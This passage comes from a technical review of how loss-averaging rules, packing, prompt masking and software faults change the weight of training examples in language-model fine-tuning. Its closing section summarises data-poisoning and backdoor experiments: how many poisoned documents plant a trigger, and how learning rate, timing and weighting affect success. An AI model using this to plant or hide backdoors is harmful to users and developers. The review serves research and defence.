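| ChatGLM3-6B, packing | 5.76 | 65.0 | 45.1 | 42.8 | 47.2 |
| ChatGLM3-6B, packing with example weights | 6.21 | 64.0 | 44.4 | 44.2 | 45.5 |
| Llama-2-7B, no packing | 5.95 | 62.8 | 42.7 | 41.6 | 43.6 |
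| Llama-2-7B, packing | 5.89 | 61.7 | 40.4 | 42.0 | 43.9 |
| Llama-2-7B, packing with example weights | 6.10 | 60.8 | 41.3 | 43.1 | 43.3 |

Example weighting raised the LongBench-Chat score by 8 per cent for one model and 4 per cent for the other, so the headline figure of 10 per cent overstates the gain. Summarisation scores also rose, but scores on single-document questions and MMLU fell slightly for both models. LongBench-Chat has only 50 requests, so the gain of 0.21 for Llama-2-7B equals one extra point on ten or eleven answers.

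The unpacked runs give a rough idea of the noise. They used a batch size of eight on eight GPUs, with twelve gradient accumulation steps. If each GPU held one example and averaged its own losses, as is usual, these runs also used the example mean. Their scores should then resemble the weighted runs' scores, but on LongBench-Chat they are closer to the scores from unweighted packing. For ChatGLM3-6B, part of the gap may arise because the unpacked runs limited inputs to 56,000 tokens instead of 64,000. For Llama-2-7B, the input limits were the same.

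The higher score on long documents is also surprising, because example weighting reduced the weight of the longest training examples. A pack held twelve examples on average, so an example long enough to fill a pack alone had about twelve times the average weight before the correction. Bai and colleagues suggest that the uneven weights had made training less stable.

In *LongWriter*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) set out to train models that could write more than 10,000 words in one response. Their training data combined 180,000 ordinary chat examples with 6,000 examples that had long responses, mostly between 2,000 and 10,000 words. They found that the example mean led to worse performance on tasks with long outputs and chose the token mean instead, but they give no scores for the example mean.

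The weights make their finding plausible. The 6,000 examples are 3.2 per cent of the dataset, so they carry 3.2 per cent of the weight under the example mean. If we assume that their responses average 5,000 words and the ordinary ones 400, they carry about 29 per cent under the token mean. The example mean also gives a token in a 10,000-token response one fiftieth of the coefficient of a token in a 200-token response. The loss on each token that continues the long response therefore counts for much less than the loss on the token that ends the short one.

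*LongAlign* favored the example mean over a mean of pack means, while *LongWriter* favored the token mean over the example mean. These results are compatible because the two studies tested different alternatives on different skills. *LongAlign* did not test a true token mean, and its long examples were long mainly because of their prompts, on which no loss was computed. In *LongWriter*, the responses themselves were long, and the skill being tested was writing at that length. A model can learn to read a long document from a short supervised answer, but it can only learn to write thousands of words from examples with responses that long.

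*LongWriter* also measures the effect of a small subset directly, in two experiments. When Bai and colleagues retrained without the 6,000 long examples, the model's score for matching requested lengths above 4,000 words fell from 80.3 to 0. They also fine-tuned GLM-4-9B on chat data with a cap on response length. Raising the cap from 1,000 to 2,000 words added back less than 2 per cent of the data and doubled the length of the model's longest responses, from about 900 words to 1,800. These are behavioural effects in the strict sense, because the researchers removed the subset and trained again. They did not repeat either experiment under a second averaging rule, so the results do not show how much of the effect depended on the averaging rule.

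### What packing changes besides the weights

Many developers first face these questions when they turn on packing. Published comparisons of packing with padding may not isolate the effect of weights, because packing can change other things too. If the trainer keeps the number of sequences per batch the same, each update covers more examples. Unless the software blocks it, the model can also attend to unrelated examples earlier in the pack and use their text as context for its predictions.

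In *LongAlign*, Bai and colleagues controlled the comparison by blocking attention between examples and giving every method about 96 examples per update. Packing, with the loss averaged within each pack and then across packs, scored 0.11 and 0.06 points below unpacked training in two comparisons on LongBench-Chat. These differences are too small to distinguish from noise, and packing took less than half the time.

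Comparisons without these controls have found much larger differences. *Packing Analysis* fine-tuned Llama 3 models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters on four datasets of 69,000 to 1.2 million conversations. Greedy packing beat padding on the average of six benchmarks in all eight combinations of model and dataset, by 0.75 to 4.42 points. But both methods used the same learning rate and number of sequences per update. On the largest dataset, the smaller model took 33,064 updates with padding and 5,104 with packing, so each packed update covered about 6.5 times as many conversations.

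Wang and colleagues attribute the gains to the greater variety of contexts in a packed sequence. Larger batches and fewer updates could also explain the gains, for instance by keeping the model closer to its pretrained state. A padded run with equally large batches would help separate the two explanations, but the main comparison doesn't include one.

The same study's two packing methods offer a cleaner comparison. On TULU, a dataset of 326,000 conversations, random and greedy packing took almost the same number of updates (1,928 and 1,956 for the smaller model). Greedy packing scored higher on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, by 3.9 points for the smaller model and 5.8 for the larger one. Wang and colleagues argue that keeping conversations whole, as greedy packing does, teaches the model when to use earlier turns. But greedy packing also groups conversations of similar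 length, so if the software averaged the loss by pack, the loss weights differed too.

Wang and colleagues found that context from other examples can do harm. When they packed 200,000 single-turn examples, the model's score dropped significantly on MATH, a set of competition problems, which they presented after a few worked examples. They suggest that the model had learned to ignore earlier text because the earlier text in its training packs was always irrelevant. Adding multi-turn conversations equal to 2.5% to 5% of the data brought the score back to normal. Here too, a few per cent of the examples changed a general habit, but the drop did not occur with a second single-turn dataset, which they think may have been of higher quality.

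Yu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *LIONs*, found an even larger advantage for packing. They fine-tuned Gemma-2b on 10,000 examples and measured the average score on OpenLLM, a collection of reasoning, mathematics and knowledge tests. With loss on responses only, padding lowered the score from the base model's 46.5 to 43.6, while packing raised it to 48.3. They suspect that padded training overfits to the chat template, the fixed text that marks the start of each turn, because every padded sequence begins with it.

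Truncation could also explain the result. According to the dataset statistics in *LIONs*, these 10,000 examples average about 8,000 tokens, but the maximum sequence length was 2,048. Padding cuts off whatever exceeds the maximum, whereas packing can continue a long conversation in the next sequence. The packed model may therefore have trained on roughly four times as much text, in which case the comparison did not hold the data fixed. Neither this result nor the one from *Packing Analysis* isolates the effect of changing the weights.

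### Loss on the prompt

Masking the prompt changes the relative weight of examples as well as the balance between prompts and responses. In the earlier case of one long-document question and 40 short exchanges, the long example has 1.4 per cent of the weight under the token mean if the trainer masks prompts, and 50 per cent if prompt tokens count fully. If each prompt token counts a fifth as much as a response token, the long example still has 27 per cent.

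Yu and colleagues compared fully masking the prompts with not masking them. For packed training on 1.6 million examples, masking raised the OpenLLM average from 47.1 to 53.8. On 10,000 examples, it raised the average by only 0.4 points.

Other researchers have tested giving prompt tokens some weight in the loss. Huerta-Enochian and Ko (2024) found that a small weight on prompts helps when responses are short and makes little difference when they are long. Shi and colleagues (2025) gave prompts full weight and found a benefit when prompts were long and responses short, or when there were few training examples. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues, 2025) weighted the loss on prompt and response tokens separately, with each weight ranging from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. It covered five models and three datasets, for a total of 525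 training runs. Completion-only loss, the usual choice, never gave the best average over the five benchmarks. The best setting for each model and dataset beat it by an average of 6.55 per cent.

That figure overstates the gain a developer could expect. Chatterjee and colleagues picked the best of 35 settings using the same benchmarks on which they report the gain, and since the usual setting was one of the 35, the gain could not be negative. The gains recalculated from their scores are also uneven. Nine of the fifteen cases are below 5 per cent and six are above 10, with a median of 2.6 per cent.

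A later stage of the study, which trained the models further with direct preference optimisation (a preference alignment method), gives a better estimate of the gain. Choosing the weights by their scores after this stage gave an average gain of 8 per cent, while keeping the weights that had looked best before it gave 2.4 per cent. The ideal weights may change between stages, but selection on noisy scores would produce the same gap.

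One result suggests how large the noise is. For Mistral-7B trained on Tülu-v2, the best setting gave prompts no weight and responses a weight below 1. The loss formula divides by the number of tokens with non-zero weight, so this setting only multiplies the usual loss by a constant. With Adam, that should make almost no difference except through gradient clipping, yet the average score rose from 63.69 to 64.69. The one-point gain therefore reflects chance or a change in the effective step size, not a different balance between tokens.

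Chatterjee and colleagues also report that the best prompt weight tends to be higher when responses are long relative to prompts, the opposite of what the earlier studies suggest. The rank correlation is 0.5, but it is based on only three datasets. Swapping two neighbours in a perfect ranking of three items also gives 0.5, so this is hardly evidence against the earlier work. The safest conclusion from the prompt-weighting studies is that full weight on prompts often hurts, while the benefit of a small weight varies.

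### Weighting different kinds of token

Reweighting within the response has produced clearer results. Heimann and Jacob (2026), in *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains*, noticed that legal training examples consist mostly of text that carries no new fact. In their housing-law data, citations took up 81 per cent of the loss weight under the token mean and the answers only 5 per cent. They sorted the supervised tokens into answer, citation and prose, and gave each token of class $c$, which has $n_c$ tokens, a weight

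$$\omega_t\propto n_c^{\alpha-1}$$

This is the formula for averaging rules from the previous section, with token classes in place of examples and $\alpha=1-a$. Setting $\alpha=1$ gives the token mean, while $\alpha=0$ gives each class a third of the weight, which multiplies an answer token's coefficient by almost seven. A second version gives equal weight to every span (an unbroken run of tokens from one class).

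Qwen3.5-9B-Base was fine-tuned on 1,176 facts about housing law, with three seeds per method. AUC measured how well the model had learned the answers. It is the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Method | AUC on trained questions | Recall of the correct citation |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.560 | 0.580 |
| Token mean | 0.652 | 0.988 |
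| Equal weight per class | 0.760 | 0.983 |
| Equal weight per span | 0.769 | 0.972 |
| Mask the largest non-answer classes | 0.768 | 0.379 |

The standard deviation between seeds was about 0.01 for each AUC after fine-tuning, so a gain of more than 0.1 is far larger than the variation between seeds. Llama 3.1-8B showed a similar gain, from 0.630 to 0.748 with equal weight per class. Equal weighting also kept nearly all of the model's recall of citations, even though it cut their share of the weight from 81 per cent to a third. Masking the citations made recall worse than before fine-tuning. This suggests that weight has diminishing returns, and that an 81 per cent share was far more than citations required and left too little for the answers.

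The choice of groups mattered as much as reweighting. SFT-GO, an earlier method that puts extra weight on whichever group of tokens has the highest loss, reached an AUC of 0.630 with its own groups and 0.756 with the answer, citation and prose groups. On questions outside the training set, equal weight per class raised AUC only slightly, from 0.576 under the token mean to 0.603. Heimann and Jacob also report that the balance between groups changed how much fine-tuning weakened the model's safety guardrails, even when task accuracy was matched.

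This is the strongest controlled evidence that a small share of the loss weight can limit how much a model learns from a small part of the training text. However, it concerns answer tokens, which appear in every example, rather than a few unusual examples among many ordinary ones. It offers some support for giving a handful of examples more weight to increase their influence, but only by extrapolation.

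Another family of methods weights each token according to the probability the model gives it. Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT) multiplies a token's loss by that probability and treats the multiplier as a constant when it computes the gradient, so the gradient on the correct token's score shrinks from $1-p$ to $p(1-p)$. For a token with a probability of 0.10, the gradient falls from 0.90 to 0.09, while for one with a probability of 0.95 it hardly changes. In the three-example batch with the hotel recommendation, the recommendation's share of the summed gradient sizes would drop from 24 per cent to 3 per cent. Unlike length-based weights, which are fixed by the data, these weights depend on the model and change with every update. They favour tokens the model already rates as probable, which is a handicap when the aim is to teach it something new. In the housing-law experiment, DFT reached an AUC of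 0.529 and a citation recall of 0.483, both below the scores of the untrained model. Heimann and Jacob argue that methods of this kind weight each token by its own difficulty or plausibility and so miss the role it plays in the text.

### Seeds, learning rates and rare behaviours

The speech study used eight seeds and the housing-law study used three, but most of the other comparisons use one run per condition. The differences they report are often a point or less, and multiplying the loss by a constant changed Mistral-7B's results by about as much.

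A rule can also do better only because it suits the learning rate the researchers happened to use. *Packing Analysis*, *LIONs* and the prompt-weighting study each used one rate per model for all the methods they compared. Wang and colleagues tested the common advice to raise the learning rate in proportion to the batch size, and found that it worked for padding but not for packing. A shared rate may therefore favour one method, and scaling it with batch size does not remove the bias. A fairer test would tune the rate separately for each rule and compare the best results. Heimann and Jacob repeated their comparison at several learning rates and report that group balancing kept its advantage.

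Benchmark averages are also poorly suited to detecting changes in rare behaviours. If five of IFEval's roughly 500 prompts asked for travel advice and a poisoned model recommended the attacker's hotel in all five, the score would change by at most one point, and not at all if the answers still followed the instructions. A backdoor with a secret trigger would not change any score, because no benchmark prompt contains the trigger. An averaging rule could therefore multiply the influence of a few poisoned examples, or of a few examples written to instil a value, while most of these experiments still showed little or no difference in scores.

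The *LongWriter* results show that a test can almost entirely miss the effect of a small subset. Removing the 6,000 long examples wiped out the model's length score on the longest requests, but the length score on requests for fewer than 500 words fell only from 83.9 to 83.8.

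## Software faults and published training recipes

Many developers never choose an averaging rule and use the one their training software applies. *What Broke & Why* describes the same choice in reinforcement learning as one that "most people don't know they're choosing". From 2021 or earlier until October 2024, some widely used software also applied a different rule from the one its users expected. Other developers have published their choice of rule and their reasons for it. These cases show which rules people train with, but they are weaker evidence of how a rule affects a model, because developers usually change several things between one model and the next.

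### The gradient accumulation fault

Gradient accumulation should give the same update as processing the whole batch at once. Unsloth credits a user named Zhaofeng with noticing in 2021 that splitting a batch into micro-batches raised the training loss. Benjamin Marie ran into the problem again in October 2024. Daniel and Michael Han, who develop Unsloth, traced it to the denominator, because the software was computing a mean of means instead of a token mean. A popular explanation had been rounding error, which builds up when software adds many gradients in low-precision arithmetic, but researchers saw the same gap when they accumulated in 32-bit precision. The Hans published their findings on 15 October and worked with Hugging Face on a fix for its trainers, which they announced two days later.

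The Hans reproduced the fault with batches of 16 examples, which they processed 16, 8, 4, 2 or 1 at a time. They compared the trained LoRA weights from each split with those from the undivided batch. The L2 distance (the square root of the summed squared differences) grew from 0.0196 to 0.0286 as the batch was split into more steps. They estimated that rounding accounted for 0.0068, so most of the difference came from the denominator.

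These distances are hard to interpret without knowing how large the weights were or how far apart two runs with different random seeds would end up, and they don't measure differences in the models' behaviour. The Hans also write that their fix cut the distance by more than a factor of ten. That would bring 0.0286 below 0.003, which is less than the rounding error alone, so the figures presumably come from different comparisons.

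The fault made the averaging rule depend on the developer's hardware. With the same script and data, a developer whose GPU could hold only one example at a time got the example mean, while one with a larger GPU got something closer to the token mean. In the three-example batch, the hotel recommendation would have a third of the weight on the first GPU and 2 per cent on a GPU that could hold the whole batch.

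The Allen Institute for AI discovered the fault while developing Tülu 3, an open model. Models fine-tuned with its own framework, Open-Instruct, did not perform as well as models trained in other settings, such as on Google's TPU chips. The institute attributed the gap largely to the way Hugging Face's Transformers library averaged losses under gradient accumulation and across devices. It switched to summing the token losses without dividing, so that the way a batch was split no longer affected the result, and the sum became its usual choice in Open-Instruct. Weighting all tokens equally also generally worked better on its early data mixtures, which was a second reason to use the sum.

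To choose the settings, the Tülu 3 team fine-tuned Llama 3.0 on an older dataset with several loss types and learning rates. Summing the loss with a learning rate of $5\times10^{-6}$ scored best, and training for more than two epochs brought no further gain. That rate is only four times smaller than the current default in Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer*, which uses a mean. One would expect such a small difference if Adam cancelled most of the change in scale between a sum and a mean.

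The team's runs with different random seeds show roughly how large a difference between loss types must be to stand out from chance variation. On the final dataset, the 8-billion-parameter model's average scores ranged from 59.8 to 60.1 over five seeds, while the 70-billion-parameter model's ranged from 70.0 to 72.6 over three. A one-point gain from a new loss would therefore exceed the variation between seeds for the small model but fall within it for the large one.

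### Faulty baselines in published research

The October 2024 fix did not reach every training framework. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, April 2026) shows the consequences. Several research groups had reported that mixed-policy methods, which blend imitation of expert solutions with reinforcement learning (RL), beat the standard sequence of supervised fine-tuning followed by RL. The paper found that many of these comparisons used fine-tuning baselines weakened by two software faults.

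One fault was again the mean of means. OpenRLHF, an open-source training framework, averaged the loss on each device and micro-batch before combining the results, as did Llama-Factory and early versions of verl. Verl's developers corrected this in November 2025, a year after the fix in Transformers. OpenRLHF and Llama-Factory still had the fault when the paper came out, and Limozin and colleagues submitted a correction to OpenRLHF.

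The other fault was in DeepSpeed, a library for training large models on several GPUs. DeepSpeed can save GPU memory by running the optimiser on the CPU. After a code change in September 2024, it copied gradients to the CPU only for the first micro-batch of each update, so the optimiser never received the rest. The fault could affect any framework, including OpenRLHF, Llama-Factory and Hugging Face's TRL, that used this feature with certain DeepSpeed settings. DeepSpeed's developers have since merged a fix.

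The optimiser fault changed the weight of examples more drastically than any averaging rule does, because it gave every example outside the first micro-batch a weight of zero. If each update uses eight micro-batches and the trainer reshuffles the data for each of three epochs, an example has a $(7/8)^3$, or 67 per cent, chance of never reaching the optimiser. Someone auditing the dataset could not detect this from the data or the stated recipe.

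To measure the effect of each fault separately, Limozin and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 46,000 mathematics problems with solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. They ran OpenRLHF with neither fault fixed, each fixed alone, and both fixed, using three seeds each time. They also ran verl as an independent check. The scores are averages over five mathematics benchmarks and MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge.

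| Software | Average score | Standard deviation between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| OpenRLHF with both faults | 48.3 | 0.8 |
| Aggregation fixed | 49.1 | 0.9 |
| Optimiser fixed | 53.4 | 0.4 |
| Both fixed | 54.0 | 0.2 |
| verl | 53.8 | 0.1 |

Fixing aggregation added 0.8 points while the optimiser fault remained and 0.6 points once it was fixed, or 14 and 11 per cent of the total gain of 5.7 points. The 0.8-point gain is no larger than the variation between seeds, so it could easily be chance. The 0.6-point gain is somewhat more convincing, because those runs varied less and five of the six benchmarks improved, but with three seeds it is still not statistically significant by the usual standard.

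This experiment was meant to repair a baseline, but it is one of the few in supervised fine-tuning that change only the averaging rule. It probably understates how much the rule can matter, because the training responses were all long reasoning traces, averaging about 4,200 tokens with a cap of 8,192. Groups of such responses differ much less in length than groups that mix one-word answers with proofs, so the mean of means was already fairly close to the token mean.

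The loss curves fit this explanation. Fixing aggregation made the reported loss steadier from step to step but did not change its average, whereas the Hans always saw a higher loss with the fault. The unchanged average suggests that, in this dataset, a group's loss per token was almost unrelated to its number of supervised tokens.

The combined correction had a substantial effect on research built on these baselines. Limozin and colleagues report that fine-tuning alone scored 52.2 on a set of six mathematics benchmarks, against a published 50.1 for LUFFY, a mixed-policy method whose developers had used OpenRLHF for their baseline. Adding RL raised the score to 57.0, against 53.2 for SRFT, the best published mixed-policy method. With Llama-3.1-8B, the standard sequence of fine-tuning then RL scored 43.7 on a slightly different set, while the best mixed-policy method scored 21.5. However, SRFT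 still scored higher on three tests outside mathematics, at 62.5 to 59.9.

Little of this was due to averaging. SRFT's own fine-tuning baseline was weak mainly because it used a learning rate a tenth as high and a batch twice as large. When Limozin and colleagues reproduced those settings, the average score fell from 53.8 to 48.3. These ordinary but unsuitable settings therefore lowered the score about as much as both faults together, and roughly eight times as much as the wrong averaging rule.

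Limozin and colleagues could not establish exactly how every baseline was trained. ReLIFT's developers used Llama-Factory but had not released their configuration, and HPT's developers gave no details of their fine-tuning settings, so Limozin and colleagues had to assume that both methods inherited the faults. The missing settings would also make it difficult to calculate the weight shares in those baselines, even with the full dataset.

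### Current library defaults

According to Hugging Face's documentation, the trainer in the current version of Transformers counts the prediction targets in all the micro-batches of an update, and the loss function divides the summed loss by that total. TRL, the library that contains *SFT Trainer*, also counts targets across devices by default, so its default loss is the mean over all target tokens in the batch.

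A developer who writes a custom loss function can lose the division by target count without noticing. The trainer passes the count to the function, but if the function does not accept it, the trainer divides by the number of accumulation steps instead. If the function returns the average loss of each micro-batch, the model then trains on a mean of means, which is the 2024 fault again. If it returns a sum, every token in the dataset has the same coefficient, as in Open-Instruct.

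Version 1.12 of TRL has three built-in loss types. Two compute the ordinary token loss in different ways, and the third, Dynamic Fine-Tuning, weights tokens by their probability. None implements the example mean or square-root weighting, so anyone who wants either rule has to write a custom loss function, which can introduce errors.

Other defaults also change the weights, sometimes by more than the averaging rule would. According to Hugging Face, *SFT Trainer* computes loss on the completion alone when the dataset stores prompts and completions separately. When the dataset stores each conversation as one list of messages, the trainer computes loss on the full sequence unless the developer asks for assistant replies only. Two developers with the same conversations in different formats would therefore train with different weights. In the three-example batch, the hotel example would have 2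 per cent of the weight in the first format and 7 per cent in the second. The recommendation itself would fall from 2 per cent to 1.4 per cent, with the rest of the example's weight on its prompt.

The length limit has a larger effect. By default, *SFT Trainer* keeps the first 1,024 tokens of each sequence and discards the rest. A question about a long document, with a 7,950-token prompt and a 50-token answer, would lose its entire answer and have no weight under completion-only loss. The ten 2,000-token responses that had 16.8 per cent of the weight in a dataset of 1,000 examples would have at most 9.4 per cent. Truncation would also remove text that came late in a long response, whether it was an attacker's content or the conclusion of a carefully written demonstration of some value.

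Packing is off by default. When it is on, the length limit sets the pack size, and the default method fits examples together and cuts off whatever exceeds the limit. Packing should not change the token mean, because the standard loss divides by the number of targets in the whole batch. A custom loss that averages over each sequence it receives would instead compute a mean of pack means.

To reconstruct the weights, an auditor therefore needs the name and version of the training library, the data format, the length limit and any custom loss code.

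### The spread of square-root weighting

Among developers who publish their choice of rule, square-root weighting has become common for models that handle both images and text. Such models have used it since at least InternVL 2.5, described in *Expanding Performance Boundaries of Open-Source Multimodal Models* (2024). The InternVL team called the rule "square averaging" and chose it as a compromise. They wrote that the token mean favours long responses and lowers benchmark scores, while the example mean biases the model towards short responses, which users like less.

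*InternVL3.5* (2025) describes the same team's later model, which used square averaging in pretraining. *ACE-Brain-0* (2026), on a model for robots and other physical agents, adopts the rule for the same two reasons. Bie and colleagues also used it in LLaDA2.0-Uni. The software hides tokens at random and their formula counts only the hidden ones, so the same response can have a different weight each time it appears.

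The effect of adopting the rule depends on how a team averaged the loss before. *Youtu-VL 2.0* switched from the token mean, so the change reduced the weight of long examples. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a switch from the example mean, which increased that weight. Alibaba's Qwen team credits the change with improving performance on images and video without harming performance on text. However, Qwen3-VL also had three architectural changes and largely rebuilt training data, and a comparison with its predecessor can't separate their effects. The number of teams using the rule is also weak evidence for it, since later teams may have adopted it because earlier ones did.

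The InternVL team found that a few thousand examples with repetitive text could make the model fall into loops when it wrote long answers. Their fine-tuning data contained 16.3 million examples, so the repetitive ones were well under a tenth of one per cent. Square-root weighting would have kept their share of the loss small, since even a response 16 times the typical length would have had only four times the typical weight. Filtering out such examples reduced the looping but did not eliminate it, and the team suspects that noise in the pretraining data was partly responsible. The team made these observations during development, not in a controlled removal experiment, but they suggest that data that teaches a consistent habit can harm a model even when it has a small share of the loss.

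### Changing the rule between stages and tasks

NVIDIA's two-stage recipe for *Nemotron 3 Super* is the clearest published case of developers switching aggregation rules to solve a particular problem. NVIDIA reports that the second stage, which used the example mean, restored performance on tasks with long inputs and short outputs while keeping the reasoning skills from the first stage. This is plausible because a token mean gives little weight to short answers.

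The second stage changed more than the loss. The developers doubled the pack length from 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and added training examples with inputs up to that length. They wrote questions for these inputs that required several steps of retrieval or reasoning, and among the answers that agreed, they kept the one with the shortest reasoning trace. The new examples therefore targeted the same skill that recovered. The batch size fell from 64 packs to 32, so each update still covered about 16 million tokens, and the peak learning rate did not change. Testing the loss rule would require a second stage with the same new data and the token mean.

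The switch may also have been incomplete. The developers trained Nemotron 3 Super to predict several tokens ahead, using an additional loss calculated per token and given a weight of 0.3. If they kept this loss in the second stage, it continued to give long outputs extra influence. For the successor model, described in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), they supervised only the final reply in multi-turn chat examples, so the earlier replies have no weight under any averaging rule.

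An Alibaba team found a similar imbalance when training a small model to read documents (*OvisOCR3 Technical Report*, 2026). They balanced a dataset of 8.8 million examples so that each of five task families supplied 16 to 23 per cent, but the number of supervised tokens was still very uneven. In the table below, the first and last columns follow from their figures, and the middle column is an estimate that assumes equal response lengths within each row.

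| Task | Weight under example mean | Square-root weighting (estimate) | Weight under token mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| General text recognition | 22.8% | 12% | 5.2% |
| Extracting fields from forms | 16.1% | 7% | 2.5% |
| The three other task families | 61.1% | 81% | 92.3% |

Field extraction has more than six times as much weight under the example mean as under the token mean. The team trained two copies of the model, one with each rule, and then merged their parameters. They report that the example mean worked better on tasks with short responses, including the first two in the table. Merging the parameters is not equivalent to training with an intermediate rule, because the parameters of each copy changed differently during training. The next stage, in which the model learned from larger specialist models, used a token mean again, so the final model reflects both rules in proportions that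 are hard to calculate.

*MusTBench* (2026), on a model that answers questions about music, extends the example mean. It averages the training loss within each example, then within each type of question, then over the types that appear in the minibatch. This stops a common type from dominating, but it can give a single example a very large weight. Suppose a minibatch has 13 questions of one type and one question of each of three others. Each of the three lone questions has 25 per cent of the weight, 13 times as much as each question of the common type. A poisoned example of a rare type would get the same extra weight, so the limit that the example mean places on a small subset's influence no longer holds.

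*Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025), on a Polish language model, describes changing the learning rate instead of the loss. The rate is multiplied by the square root of the ratio of supervised tokens in the batch to a fixed baseline, so a batch with four times as many tokens gets twice the learning rate. With a token mean, each token's coefficient then scales as 1/√T, where T is the number of supervised tokens in the batch. This is halfway between the 1/T scaling of a mean and the constant coefficient of a sum. Adam's rescaling cancels a change in the size of the loss but not a change in the learning rate.

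*Agaram 2.5B* shows how hard it would be to isolate the effect of an averaging rule by comparing successive models. Some of its fine-tuning runs started from the base model and others from an earlier checkpoint. The developers also revised the data during development and used pilot runs to choose the learning rate and data mix for the final run. One run produced a model that was better at conversation but worse at translating into Tamil than an earlier model. The developers concluded that some mixtures had given translation too little weight, and translation makes up about a fifth of the supervised tokens for the released model. An averaging rule could produce the same result, because a translated sentence is usually much shorter than a chat reply.

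The tokeniser also affects how much weight each language gets. On the Agaram team's samples, the tokeniser of Qwen2.5, a widely used open model, uses 9.44 tokens per Tamil word and 1.35 per English word. If a developer fine-tuned Qwen2.5 on equal numbers of words in both languages, Tamil would have seven times as much weight as English under the token mean. If the responses also had the same number of words, Tamil would have 2.6 times as much weight as English under square-root weighting and equal weight under the example mean. The Agaram team's own tokeniser uses only 1.55 tokens per Tamil word, which removes most of the extra weight before the developer chooses an aggregation rule.

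## Experiments on how few harmful examples change a model

Poisoning experiments measure how much a small subset of the training data can change a model's behaviour at whatever weight the training software gives it. In some experiments, a few dozen examples reliably changed the behaviour, but in one, 100,000 examples had almost no effect until the researchers added clean data.

### Poisoned documents in pretraining

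Souly, Rando and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments, reported in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave larger models proportionally more text, usually about 20 tokens per parameter. The training text included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents designed to teach the model to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. They measured the attack's success by comparing the perplexity of the model's output with and without the trigger. An increase of more than 50 with the trigger meant the text was visibly degraded.

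With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents held about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035 per cent of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest. Pretraining normally counts the loss on every token, so these percentages are also the poison's share of the loss weight under the token mean. The attack worked on the largest model even though this share was 22 times smaller than for the smallest.

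The larger models in this comparison also had more clean training data. If larger models learn more from each document, that could hide the extra clean text weakening the poison's effect. Two further tests make a large hidden effect unlikely. The team trained the two smallest models on half and double the usual amount of text, with similar results. They then taught a single partly trained model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger, varying the poisoned fraction from 0.1 to 5 per cent. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples used in training.

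The one exception was that the model needed more poisoned examples when they were concentrated in fewer, denser batches. Souly and colleagues suggest that the model has to take a certain number of successive steps on poisoned data. If so, doubling the loss weight of each poisoned example should help an attacker less than doubling the number of poisoned examples, because extra weight makes steps larger but doesn't add more of them.

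### Count and proportion in fine-tuning

The same team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger was present. They varied the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, made one pass through the data and took the median of five runs per setting. The number of poisoned examples mattered most. In a language-switching experiment on GPT-3.5-turbo, the attack success rate passed 80 per cent with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. Ninety examples are 9 per cent of the smallest dataset and 0.09 per cent of the largest.

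Clean data did have a slight effect. For GPT-3.5-turbo, the team fitted the success rate with

$$\text{ASR}=\left(\frac{2}{n}\right)^{0.9^{\beta}}$$

where $n$ is the size of the dataset and $\beta$ is the number of poisoned examples. To keep the success rate constant as $n$ grows, $0.9^{\beta}$ must shrink in proportion to $1/\log(n/2)$. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples therefore takes only about five more poisoned ones, and the corresponding formula for Llama gives about three. The team warns that other formulas could fit the same results, so these numbers are rough.

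Other fine-tuning studies also find that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their proportion, but their thresholds differ. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) reports a threshold of about 50 examples for a backdoor that makes a model agree to harmful requests, across datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples and models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) did 161 fine-tuning runs on a backdoor in a software agent. None succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when these made up nearly half of the data. A "near-constant" number therefore holds only for a given behaviour and training setup, and a defender can't apply it to another.

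In the GPT-3.5-turbo experiment, raising the learning rate by a factor of 16 cut the number of poisoned examples needed from 90 to 20. The position of the poisoned examples in the dataset also matters. When the learning rate fell steadily during training, poisoned examples at the end had little effect because the last steps were tiny. Those at the start also had little effect because the clean training that followed gradually removed the backdoor. Two examples with the same loss weight can therefore have very different effects depending on when the model sees them.

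The Llama result also depends on which clean data the team varied. For every poisoned example, they included one harmful request without the trigger, answered with a refusal. The rest of the clean data was harmless instructions, and only that part grew to 100,000 examples. The experiment shows that adding unrelated data barely weakens a backdoor, but not what would happen if a trainer kept the number of poisoned examples fixed and added thousands of refusals.

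### Where proportion or model size seems to matter

Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonBench*, poisoned the preference data used after SFT, so that a trigger would make models mention a particular company or political topic. They varied the poisoned fraction from 0.01 to 5 per cent and found that the logarithm of the target's frequency rose roughly in a straight line with the fraction. For Llama-3-8B and one of the targets, the fit was

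$$\log f = 143.37\,r-7.41$$

where $f$ is the frequency and $r$ is the poisoned fraction. With natural logarithms, which match the reported frequencies, each additional percentage point of poison makes the target about 4.2 times as frequent.

Fu and colleagues' formula suggests that going from no poison to 0.1 per cent makes mentions of this target only 15 per cent more frequent, from about six in 10,000 responses. For this target, that seems to contradict their conclusion that even a minimal amount of poison can substantially change a model. The results also can't separate the effect of the proportion of poisoned examples from the effect of their number, since both rise together when the dataset stays the same size.

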